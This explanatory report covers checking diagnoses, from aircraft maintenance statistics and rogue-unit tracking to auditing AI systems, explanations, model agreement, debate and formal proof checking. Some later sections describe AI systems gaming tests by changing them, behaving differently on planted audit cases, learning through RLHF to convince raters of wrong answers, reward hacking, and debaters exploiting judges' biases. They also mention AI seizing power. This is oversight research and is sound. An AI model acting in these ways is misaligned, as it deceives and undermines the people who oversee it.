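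Under Airbus's troubleshooting manual, a passed ground test is no longer enough to close a fault after its third occurrence. Staff should then keep working through the fault-isolation steps until they resolve it, even if they have never reproduced it. Repeated warnings are much stronger evidence of a fault than a single one. If 1 aircraft in 1,000 has a fault that triggers a warning on half its flights, and healthy aircraft produce a false warning on 1 percent of flights, a single warning indicates a real fault only about 5 percent of the time. That figure rises to 71 percent after warnings on two successive flights and 99 percent after three. This assumes that false warnings are independent, but a bad cable or an overly tight limit would also produce repeated warnings. Repetition therefore shows that something is wrong on that aircraft, but not which part to replace.

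### Putting the suspect unit back

When a fault disappears after a replacement, the old unit may have caused it, or the technician may have fixed a loose connector while changing the unit. The technician can test which explanation is right by reinstalling the old unit. If the fault returns and then disappears again with the spare, the old unit almost certainly caused it. If the fault does not return, the connector is the more likely cause.

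Many aircraft carry pairs of identical units, which technicians can swap to locate a fault. If the fault moves with the unit, the unit is faulty; otherwise, the cause is the wiring or something else connected on the original side of the aircraft. The maintenance crews of AirAsia 8501 unintentionally did something similar when they replaced the same computer twice in two days and the warning still came back. This was good evidence that the fault was elsewhere, but nobody seems to have drawn that conclusion.

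Intermittent faults make the method slow. If a faulty unit misbehaves on one test run in five, it has an 80 percent chance of passing any single run after the technician reinstalls it. The technician would need 14 clean runs to bring the chance of a faulty unit passing them all below 5 percent. Every extra swap also risks damaging a connector. The method mainly suits faults that appear on the ground, because nobody should fly with a suspect unit as a test.

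### Confirming the repair in service

The organization can watch the repaired aircraft instead of reinstalling the old unit. How long this takes depends on how often the fault appeared before the repair. If the fault is still present and appears on a share q of flights, the chance of n clean flights in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The table gives the number of flights needed to bring this chance below 5 percent, which is about 3/q for rare faults.

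| Flights on which the fault appeared | Clean flights needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The flights also have to include the conditions in which the fault appeared. Workshops can reproduce some of these conditions in a chamber that heats, cools and shakes the unit. Hockley and Lacey found that one such chamber had revealed problems that the Royal Air Force's normal workshop tests could not, and that staff considered heat and vibration tests very useful for many items. No workshop test could reproduce the forces of a hard turn.

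A long run of clean flights can be misleading. In the earlier case of the smoking F-16 radar unit, built-in test had reported a fault in the unit on about a third of the aircraft's flights, so the 28 clean flights in a row after the replacement were extremely unlikely to be luck. Yet the fault indications returned. The new unit may have developed its own fault, or something else on the aircraft may have damaged both units. According to Dumond and colleagues, pilots had noted trouble locking on to targets within a week of the smoke. An outcome check that included the pilots' notes would have raised doubts sooner than built-in test alone.

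The workshop's repair record cannot replace watching the aircraft. Dumond and colleagues estimated that as many as 20 percent of workshop repairs were done on components that were not broken.

### Tracking units and aircraft

A bench test checks a unit against fixed limits, while tracking compares it with other units of the same kind. For every removal, the organization records the unit's serial number, the aircraft, the reason and the hours since installation. If one unit causes complaints on several aircraft, the unit is probably faulty. If one aircraft has the same complaint with several units, the fault is probably in the aircraft. A complaint that appears across the fleet suggests a problem with the design or the diagnostic test. In *Component No Fault Found*, Thomas Carroll, who managed reliability engineering at US Airways, recommended combining the unit's and the aircraft's histories.

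Without tracking, bad units accumulate among the spares. In *Rogue Units* (2001), Carroll gave the example of a shelf with four spares. A unit whose fault the bench test cannot detect comes back from the workshop and replaces a good one on the shelf. After this happens twice, a technician has an even chance of picking a bad spare. Carroll estimated that a rogue unit typically went through six more installations and cost the maintenance division about $50,000, not counting delays.

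Carroll's example of a warning sign was three consecutive installations of less than 1,000 hours each. About 66 percent of the units that the airline suspected turned out to be rogue, and the others had been unlucky. The share of healthy units that such a rule flags depends on the equipment. If healthy units come off at random after an average of 3,000 hours, about 2 percent will have three short installations in a row, compared with about 25 percent if the average is 1,000 hours. Airbus advises airlines to set their own thresholds and to watch long periods as well as short ones, because intermittent faults can become more frequent as a part deteriorates.

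Carroll reported that finding and fixing rogue units more than doubled the time between removals for one component. In ordinary improvement programs, a gain of 10 to 20 percent a year counted as a success. Carroll may have picked an especially good example, but Dumond and colleagues' figures make a large gain plausible. Lemons made up about 9 percent of the F-15 radar's digital processors and provided only 3 percent of the flying hours.

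Tracking has to cover the whole supply of a part. In *The Intermittent Testing Void* (2015), Anderson warned that when flight-line crews blacklist a unit they distrust, it ends up with another squadron. The US military standard *MIL-STD-1798C* describes an Air Force program meant to prevent this. The program uses serial numbers to identify units that enter repair abnormally often, then fixes them or removes them from supply. People also have to use the records. Hockley and Lacey found that one local database identified rogue units, so staff could quarantine them. But the British defense ministry's own tool for finding repeated faults did not work for every fleet and took several menus to reach.

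### Auditing a random sample

A random audit can begin without any sign of trouble, whereas the checks above all start with one, such as an alarm or a unit that keeps coming back. The auditor picks cases at random from all the machine's diagnoses, including those where it reported no fault, and specialists examine each selected case thoroughly.

If the machine is wrong in a share p of all cases, the chance that n random cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1 percent and 300 cases, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent, and the chance is even lower for higher error rates. After a clean audit of 300 random cases, we can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. As with clean flights, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean cases.

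If the audit finds one error in 300 cases, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent, and if it finds three, the limit rises to about 2.6 percent. If the specialists would recognize only half of the machine's errors, a clean audit of 300 cases supports a limit of 2 percent instead of 1.

The calculation works only if every case had the same chance of selection. Otherwise, verification bias can hide the errors. Suppose a machine has judged 100,000 cases. It reported a fault in 1,000 of them and was right every time. It reported no fault in the other 99,000 and was wrong in 1,980 of those. Its overall error rate is about 2 percent, but an auditor who examines 300 of its fault reports will find no errors. A random sample of 300 from all 100,000 cases would contain about six errors on average, and only about one such sample in 400 would contain none.

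Complaints are no better as a source. An audit of 300 complaints could find mistakes in most of them even if the machine is seldom wrong. It could also find few mistakes even if the machine misses hundreds of faults that have no obvious effect.

Even a properly random audit can be too reassuring when faults are rare. If 1 unit in 1,000 is faulty, a machine that never reports a fault is wrong only 0.1 percent of the time. It would get through an audit of 300 cases without an error about three times in four. To test whether a machine detects faults, the auditor needs a sample with enough faults in it.

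A small US Navy test found faults in units that were thought to be healthy. *Navy's First Intermittent Fault Detection & Isolation System (IFDIS)* (Gardner, 2015) describes how a depot took five generator control units it had already passed as ready for use and had their chassis retested with the equipment Anderson's company sells. Four of the five had intermittent circuits, and the depot concluded that it had been unknowingly sending faulty chassis back to the fleet. The finding was useful because nobody had suspected those five units. But five units are far too few for a precise rate (the result is compatible with anything from about 28 to 99 percent), and the depot chose a type of unit that was already causing trouble.

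### Planting known faults

An organization that needs more faults to test the AI on can create them. It can plant a fault in a unit, or add a unit it knows is faulty to the normal work, and check whether the AI diagnoses it correctly. Nobody has to work out the right answer, because the organization already knows it. If the AI finds all of 59 planted faults, the organization can be 95 percent confident that the AI detects at least 95 percent of faults of that kind.

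NCMS's *Taking Aim at Hard-to-Hit, Intermittent Wiring Faults with Improved Test Equipment* describes an emulator, funded by the US military, that produces intermittent faults on demand so that buyers can compare testers before relying on them. NCMS, a manufacturing research group, ran the project with several companies that make test equipment, but the emulator is useful regardless of who paid for it because it can show that a tester performs worse than advertised.

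The test set should also include healthy equipment. According to NCMS's *Wiring Issues Solved at NSWC Crane*, a portable tester from Anderson's company found intermittent faults in 99 percent of the wiring systems it examined, all of which had passed standard tests. That could mean that nearly all military wiring is faulty, or that the tester reacts to tiny, harmless interruptions. Telling these explanations apart requires testing wiring known to be good. Air Force staff said a related tester caught very brief interruptions that were "not yet causing a problem", which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

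Organizations can also plant wrong diagnoses to test technicians and give them practice in spotting errors. Someone must keep a reliable list of the planted diagnoses, because if one is forgotten, an aircraft could fly with a fault.

Planted faults only cover failures that somebody has foreseen, and they may also be easier to find than real ones. For example, a cut wire is a permanent fault, while the worn joint it is meant to represent fails for a millisecond at a time.

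### What the programs achieved

The program with the best figures repaired a radio-frequency unit in the F-16's radar. Air Force technicians had set aside more than 70 of these units after trying every replacement part they had. In 2009, the workshop at Hill Air Force Base in Utah received a tester from Anderson's company, combined with a heat and vibration chamber. By November 2010, the workshop had tested 171 units, including 131 it had considered beyond repair, and 86 were back in service, according to the base newspaper, Hilltop Times (2010). Operating time between depot repairs had risen from 315 to 731 hours.

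Les Stone, who directed the maintenance squadron, gave later figures alongside Anderson in 2015. By then, the workshop had tested more than 400 units, and Stone, like Anderson, put the share with intermittent faults at about 60 percent. Time between depot repairs had risen from 290 to 926 hours. Stone didn't explain why the starting figure of 290 hours differed from the one in 2010.

These figures are more credible than the maker's own claims because they come from the customer. But the customer had spent $2.2 million on the program and was expanding it, and there was no comparison group. Regression to the mean may also explain some of the gain if the tested units had been failing unusually often. The recovered units are better evidence than the hours, since the workshop had already tried other repairs on many of them and cracked joints seldom mend by chance.

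The new tester may not be the only reason the faults were found. Anderson described the method as a combination of serial-number tracking, heat and vibration, and simultaneous monitoring of every circuit. Heat and vibration alone might have made many of the faults detectable with ordinary instruments. To find out, the Air Force would have had to test some units in the chamber with its old equipment.

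*Demonstration of Sensor Data Integration Across Naval Aviation Maintenance* (Jolodosky and Zolotov, 2018) describes a 2017 Navy program that needed no new tester. The paper studied repairs of F/A-18 radars at a workshop in Virginia. The workshop's test bench ran a fixed sequence and stopped at the first error, which might be only a symptom. Technicians replaced a part, ran the sequence again and often found another error. Across naval aviation, the first repair attempt solved less than half of all problems. The workshop had never received the built-in test results from the aircraft, although the flight line used them every day.

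For two months, squadrons sent a printout of those results with each radar part. When workshop technicians used the data, average repair time was 45 percent lower than for other repairs that year, and they ordered 40 percent fewer parts per repair. Jolodosky and Zolotov reported 96 percent confidence in the time saving. They worked for CNA, a research organization that had proposed the program but had no equipment to sell. The main weakness is that nobody assigned the data at random, so technicians may have used the printouts mostly on easier repairs.

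None of these results compares NFF rates before and after. Stone reported that 90 percent of the circuit boards from the F-16 unit had tested as NFF before the program, but gave no later figure. Many organizations could not make this comparison. In a 2015 survey of aerospace engineers and technicians cited by NCMS, 47 percent said either that their organization did not collect data on how NFF affected maintenance or that they did not know whether it did.

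### Which conditions carry over to AI

These checks suit aircraft parts because technicians see the same kinds of unit repeatedly, can undo most replacements, and usually learn fairly soon whether a repair worked, and because a broken part does not behave differently when someone is auditing it. AI systems meet these conditions only in some jobs.

Auditing an AI system is easier when it handles many similar cases. A system that reads mammograms judges thousands of images, so a hospital can easily audit 300 at random. If the system advises on a disease that the hospital sees three times a year, collecting 300 cases would take 100 years. In software, an AI agent that sorts error reports is easy to audit, but one that moves a company's database to a new supplier may do so only once.

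Model updates can also end a series of similar cases. A clinic that receives 20 AI diagnoses a week and examines all of them needs 15 weeks to examine 300. If the developer replaces the model every three months, the clinic will never finish auditing one version before the next arrives. It can keep using the old results only if it has reason to think the new version makes the same mistakes.

Copies of a model are identical, so they all have the same flaws and none is the equivalent of a rogue unit. Tracking is still useful for finding faults outside the model. A hospital might discover that images from one scanner keep leading to wrong diagnoses, much as an airline discovers that an aircraft has a bad cable.

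**Reversible actions.** If a patient develops a rash on a drug that an AI system recommended, the doctor can stop the drug and see whether the rash clears. When the risk is small, restarting the drug can confirm the cause. Removing an organ doesn't allow this kind of check, because the surgeon cannot put it back if it turns out to be healthy. Software engineers can often undo a code change within minutes and see whether an error returns. But if the change exposed customers' data, undoing it does not make the data private again. Companies can make more actions reversible by keeping backups and trying each change on a few users first.

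**Timely outcomes.** Patients usually find out within days whether an antibiotic is working, although some infections clear up on their own, as intermittent faults do. If an AI system misses cancer on a scan, years may pass before anyone finds out. In software, people can tell whether a crash is fixed as soon as they use the program, while a security hole can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. If outcomes take two years and the developer releases a new model every six months, the user is always learning about a model four versions old.

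**Errors that do not adapt.** Unlike a physical fault such as a cracked solder joint, an AI system's errors can adapt to avoid a check, even if nobody intends this, because developers train systems on the results of checks. If a coding agent is rewarded for passing a set of tests, it may learn to write code that passes them but fails on everything else, or to change the tests. If a medical system learns from doctors' approval, it may learn to give advice that doctors accept, whether or not the advice is right. A low rate of doctors overriding the system would then partly reflect how persuasive it is.

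A system could respond differently to planted cases than to real ones if, for example, the invented patients have unusually tidy records. Its score would then be a poor measure of its ordinary work. Auditors can reduce this risk by choosing real cases at random after the system has acted, because nothing marks those cases in advance. They also need records that the system cannot alter. Random audits still do not protect against rare disasters. If 1 action in 100,000 is catastrophic, an audit of 300 random actions has about a 0.3 percent chance of including one.

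### When conditions are new

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considered what to do when a system has to work the first time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Byrnes had spent several years as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a probe that would fly through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They could test the sensor for heat and radiation beforehand, but they couldn't test it in the Sun's atmosphere.

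According to Byrnes, such engineers start by understanding exactly what the device should do in every situation they care about. They then run many tests and compare the results with their predictions, and any mismatch reveals something they missed. Byrnes doubted that anyone could write such a specification for an AI system capable of founding and running a company. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run its cloud computing business, because that kind of business did not exist.

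Byrnes nevertheless thought that AGI would need this degree of rigor. Trial and error might be enough if people could run unlimited, harmless tests of the exact thing they cared about. But a closed test cannot recreate a world in which millions of AI systems invent technologies and have a chance to seize power, and a failure in that world might leave nobody able to correct it. In a reply to a reader, Byrnes compared this to testing a car only on a warm, dry indoor track. The car might be 99.99 percent reliable there and still fail at high speed in cold rain. Engineers need to understand the car to predict how it would behave in those conditions.

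An operator can confirm that an AI system has no access to the payroll database without understanding the system. Such narrow limits also keep the system closer to the conditions in which people have tested it, though they make it less useful. Broader rules are harder to check. Byrnes responded to the objection that people need only specify what a system must not do, such as break the law, by saying that nobody knows how to achieve the understanding needed for that either. This seems right for a rule that broad.

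Byrnes was writing about future systems that act on their own across the world, and his argument is much weaker for one that reads mammograms under a radiologist's supervision. A random audit tests that system on the cases it handles. But conditions can change there too, and research on maintenance training offers some evidence about what helps when they do. In the studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, technicians who had learned procedures handled familiar faults as well as those who had learned how the system worked, but did worse on novel ones. A hospital that replaces its scanner therefore needs a new audit, and until then it depends on somebody who knows how the new images might mislead the AI.

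## Using explanations and a second AI to check the first

An audit estimates how often an AI system is wrong, but a technician with a single diagnosis needs to know whether that diagnosis is wrong. AI might help the technician judge this if the system explains its diagnosis or a second system checks it. In experiments, both methods have helped most when they pointed people to something they could verify themselves.

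### Explanations often just persuade

A language model's explanation is the text that supports its answer, such as a list of reasons or a worked calculation. It doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system, and half of the answers were wrong.

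| What came with the answer | Right answers people rejected | Wrong answers people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.8% | 21.8% |
| An explanation | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Links to sources | 26.6% | 31.8% |
| Both | 20.1% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people reject fewer right answers but also fewer wrong ones, so they mainly made people more compliant. Links alone improved both figures, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. (Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, which may be why people who saw only the answer rejected more right answers than wrong ones.)

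People accepted 70 percent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 percent when it was consistent. Looking for contradictions takes little knowledge of the subject, but a more capable system will probably contradict itself less often, even when it is wrong.

These improvements are small compared with what checking a reliable machine requires. By the override formula, people improve on a machine that is right 95 percent of the time only if they reject its wrong answers more than 19 times as often as its right ones, even if they replace every wrong answer they reject with a correct one. The people who saw only links rejected wrong answers 1.2 times as often as right ones.

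Newer experiments mostly agree. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People rejected 40.0 percent of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and that fewer people outperformed the AI when its explanations were persuasive. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), showing people a model's reasoning steps led them to judge more of its answers correct, whether or not they were.

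Experience with AI may offer some protection against misleading explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases in which people disagreed with a wrong AI suggestion. After reading a text explanation, people with no AI experience switched to the wrong suggestion 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for people with experience. But when the explanation was a bar chart, the experienced group switched 59 percent of the time, so experience with one kind of explanation may not carry over to another.

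### When an explanation helps

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argued that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. This would explain why two experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) had such different results. In both, an AI scored images, and half of the participants also saw a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the score.

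In the first experiment, Siemens factory workers looked for defects in electronic products. Workers with heatmaps rejected 96.9 percent of the AI's wrong predictions and only 1.4 percent of its right ones, a ratio of about 69. Without heatmaps, the figures were 86.4 and 6.5 percent, a ratio of about 13. The heatmaps therefore raised the ratio above the required 19.

In the second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lesions on chest X-rays. Heatmaps reduced the share of correct AI predictions the radiologists rejected from 27.6 to 17.9 percent, but the share of wrong predictions they rejected also fell, from 57.7 to 50.8 percent. Like the text explanations, the heatmaps seem to have made the radiologists more compliant.

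The likely reason is that every factory worker also had a picture of a faultless product. A worker could compare the highlighted spot with the picture to see whether a component was missing. A radiologist had no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs and still had to decide what a shadow meant. Senoner and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two groups differed in many other ways.

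Written explanations can also help people check an AI's answers when everything needed to check the explanations is on the page. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answers were right 48.5 percent of the time, and those who also saw explanations were right 72.5 percent of the time, better than the AI's 60 percent. They still left more than half of its errors uncorrected. If they had treated a 95-percent-accurate AI's answers the same way, they would have been right only 87 percent of the time.

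Leaving out the AI's conclusion may help too. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini, with help from an AI fact-checker. They focused on 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was unsure. When people saw only its search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent on the sentences it had judged correctly and did not fall on those it had misjudged. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy further, to 86 percent, on the correctly judged sentences, but significantly lowered it on the misjudged ones.

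Evidence that an AI has selected can still mislead people, as it did the physicians in the CORA study. Unlike those physicians, the participants in Jain and colleagues' study could search the web. The benefit also disappeared as participants gained practice. By then, seeing the fact-checker's verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than having no help.

A technician can check "the transmitter's power pin should carry 28 volts and carries none" by measuring the voltage. That makes it a much better explanation than "the received signal is inconsistent with a healthy transmitter," which gives the technician nothing to check. Ideally, the explanation would also state which result would count against the diagnosis and what to suspect next.

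### Two systems with the same blind spots

An organization could run a second diagnostic system on every case and act only when the two agree. How much this helps depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

according to Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Here ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. The table shows the results for two systems that are each wrong 5 percent of the time.

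| Correlation | Both wrong | First system's errors that the second avoids |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% |
| 0.75 | 3.8% | 24% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the two systems are wrong together about ten times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. If they blame different units, the disagreement reveals an error, but language models often make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

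Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, to judge simple claims, and measured the correlations among them. The average correlation between the models' text answers was about 0.25. The researchers also used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another type of probe the share rose slightly. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than their family.

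Other measurements are much higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, whereas those for human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. These figures describe errors in stated probabilities, so they can't be used directly in the formula. Some of the correlation may also come from surprising events that make every sensible forecaster wrong at once.

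Better models may share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even after accounting for characteristics such as a shared developer. If two systems improve until each is wrong only 2 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors rises to 0.8, both will be wrong in 1.6 percent of cases. That is lower than the 2.6 percent in the table, but the second system now avoids only a fifth of the first one's errors. Two systems that read the same fault log will also share any errors in the log, however different the models are.

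Taking a vote among several models doesn't necessarily help. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent. But for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

Extra models are more useful when someone can check each suggestion. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. An author can look up each reported error and dismiss any that are false, though Litvak did not count the false ones. Similarly, if two AIs blame different units, a technician with a multimeter can test both, but without an independent test the technician learns only that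 the AIs disagree.

Gorbett and colleagues also described a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The user asks both systems separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both systems accept both claims, both have made a mistake. In tests on the models' text answers, such contradictions exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that both models accepted. A technician could ask in separate sessions whether a transmitter is faulty and whether it is healthy. But this check would miss the error if both systems consistently blamed a healthy transmitter.

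### Critique and debate

A second AI can also look for flaws in the first one's reasoning, and a person then decides whether they are real. This is called AI critique. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. The judge can know less than the debaters, since each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, but the method relies on false claims being harder to defend than to refute. For instance, if one system blames the transmitter and the other blames the cable, the second might point out that the signal leaving the transmitter was normal.

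Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people in five experiments on unfamiliar scientific topics. They deliberately included about equal numbers of people with mistaken and correct beliefs about a topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

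Guessing would have produced 50 percent accuracy, which makes the gain from debate less impressive. The percentages correspond to about 92 judges, so the final accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 67 percent. The debates clearly moved people away from mistaken beliefs, but they may not have left individual judges more accurate than chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent.

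Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. An organization therefore cannot assume that debates that help its staff will also help a weaker AI judge.

Debate also did better in an earlier experiment on COVID-19 claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), raising human judges' accuracy by 6.9 percent while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 percent. But in Carro and colleagues' experiment, the single adviser had to defend the statement it was assigned, even if it was false. An ordinary AI system would give the answer it rated most likely, and a capable system is usually right.

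This makes the single adviser a weak baseline. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used a stronger one, in which people could consult a capable model that was free to give its own answer. Across two studies, extra assistance for the human judges brought no overall improvement. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, a one-round debate made no measurable difference, and showing the evidence alone worked significantly better.

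Debaters can also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The 369 human judges shifted an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) toward the side that used the trick, whether that side was right or wrong. Only 30 percent identified which side had used the trick.

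Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so 8.6 points may be too high for ordinary rhetoric. But training a model to win debates would select for effective tricks in much the same way. Liu and colleagues also reported that judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. This is weaker evidence because the speaking order was fixed within each story, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories, and one pair may have been easier.

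Judges who cited physical evidence when explaining their decision were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. They may have been better judges anyway, but the result fits the factory experiment. A debate about a diagnosis is probably most useful if it ends with a measurement that would settle the dispute.

Debate may also become less reliable as the gap in ability between the judge and the debaters grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of oversight in four kinds of game. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

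### Training a system to win approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the raters can't recognize a good answer, the model can raise its score by becoming more convincing.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The raters approve all 70, along with 9 of the 30 wrong answers, so the model gets 79 approvals. If it gets ten more answers right and the raters still approve 30 percent of the wrong ones, it gets 86. If it still gets 70 right but becomes persuasive enough that the raters approve 24 of the 30 wrong answers, it gets 94. Training on approval would favor the more persuasive model over the more accurate one, although nobody intended it.

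*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) demonstrated this effect in question answering and programming. Models trained on an imperfect measure of quality learned to exploit people's weaknesses and convince them of wrong answers. To test whether the measure was to blame, the researchers also trained models on whether their answers were correct. These models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell, and people's mistaken approvals increased much less than with the first models. In question answering, the explanations were often so unconvincing that people marked themselves as unsure.

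Later work replaced the human rater with an AI judge and had a second model criticize each answer before the judge scored it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the model that proposed the answer also replies to the criticism. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly, and RLAIF is the version of RLHF in which an AI provides the feedback. Carro and colleagues describe their work as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with standard RLAIF. They also cite another 2026 study in which debate training improved mathematical accuracy but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge.

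These results are encouraging, but they are about AI judges, and Carro and colleagues found that human and AI judges can respond quite differently to debate. For a diagnostic system, a more direct solution is to reward repairs that last rather than the technician's approval, since a technician can approve a diagnosis that doesn't fix the radar. But false labels in repair records would distort that reward too.

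### Why a proof can be checked and a diagnosis usually cannot

In mathematics, people can trust AI work that is far too long for them to read by having a computer check it. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a computer-checked version of the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human version fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents produced the computer-checked version in 24 days. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), Axiom's system writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language, and a separate checker verifies every step.

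Anthropic used the same approach for Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of AI agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, and that people wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem.

A reader can accept the result without understanding the 13 million lines, but needs to trust the checker, the three standard axioms the proof uses, and the statement of the theorem, which a program compared with the version in Lean's main mathematical library. The checker rejects any invalid step, however persuasive the agents are and whether or not they share blind spots. Human review is less certain. Reviewers took two months to find a critical gap in the first proof of the theorem that Andrew Wiles presented in 1993.

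To check a diagnosis in the same way, someone would have to specify how the equipment behaves, what the tests observed and what the diagnosis claims. Take the earlier row of three units, with a test after each one. The first test passes, and the second and third fail. The specification could be:

- A healthy unit passes on a good signal, and a faulty unit spoils it.
- All three tests work correctly, and exactly one unit is faulty.
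- The diagnosis claims that the second unit is faulty.

The proof is short. If the first unit were faulty, the first test would have failed. If the third unit were faulty, the second test would have passed. So the second unit must be the faulty one. A small program could check each step, even for equipment with thousands of parts.

Now suppose the cable leading into the second unit is loose. Every step of the proof is still valid, but the conclusion is false because the specification left out the cable. If engineers add the cable, they can prove only that the fault is in the second unit or the cable, which together form an ambiguity group. They would also have to allow for faulty tests, several faults at once, and faults that come and go between tests. Each addition makes the specification more realistic but weakens the conclusion they can prove, unless the technician takes more measurements.

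Even then, the checker could not verify that the specification matched the aircraft on the ground. The axioms and definitions fully describe the numbers in Fermat's Last Theorem, but a diagnosis is about one particular aircraft, which may have a chafed wire that no engineer thought to include in the specification. In medicine the problem is worse, because nobody can list every disease and how it would affect every patient. Software is better suited to this kind of checking, since the program is already a formal text. If an AI attributes a crash to a particular input, anyone can run the program with that input and see whether it crashes.

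A simple program can check parts of a diagnosis even without a complete specification. It can confirm that the fault log contains the readings the AI cites, and that someone has tested or ruled out every cause listed in the manual. Before the AirAsia 8501 crash, such a program could have matched the recurring fault messages to the manual and flagged the step the technicians had missed.

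## Who may overrule the diagnosis and who answers for it

A program can flag a missed repair step, but the law still leaves people to decide whether to release an aircraft or treat a patient, and they usually have to answer for the decision. Aviation rules, the EU's AI Act and US rules on medical software differ in how much independent judgment they call for from those people.

### What a signature on an aircraft certifies

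In the EU, an airliner may not fly after maintenance until someone has signed a certificate of release to service. The signer must belong to the "certifying staff", people whom an approved maintenance organization has authorized to release aircraft or parts. The signer is sometimes the technician who did the work and sometimes a colleague.

Under Part-145, the EU's rules for aircraft maintenance organizations, the signature certifies that the organization has properly carried out the maintenance ordered and knows of no breach of the rules that would endanger the flight. It does not certify the diagnosis. For example, a manual may link a fault code to a radar unit. If a technician replaces the unit as the manual describes and the radar passes its test, the signature is valid even if the real fault is in a cable. Under US rules, too, a mechanic's signature approves the aircraft's return to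 service only for the work performed.

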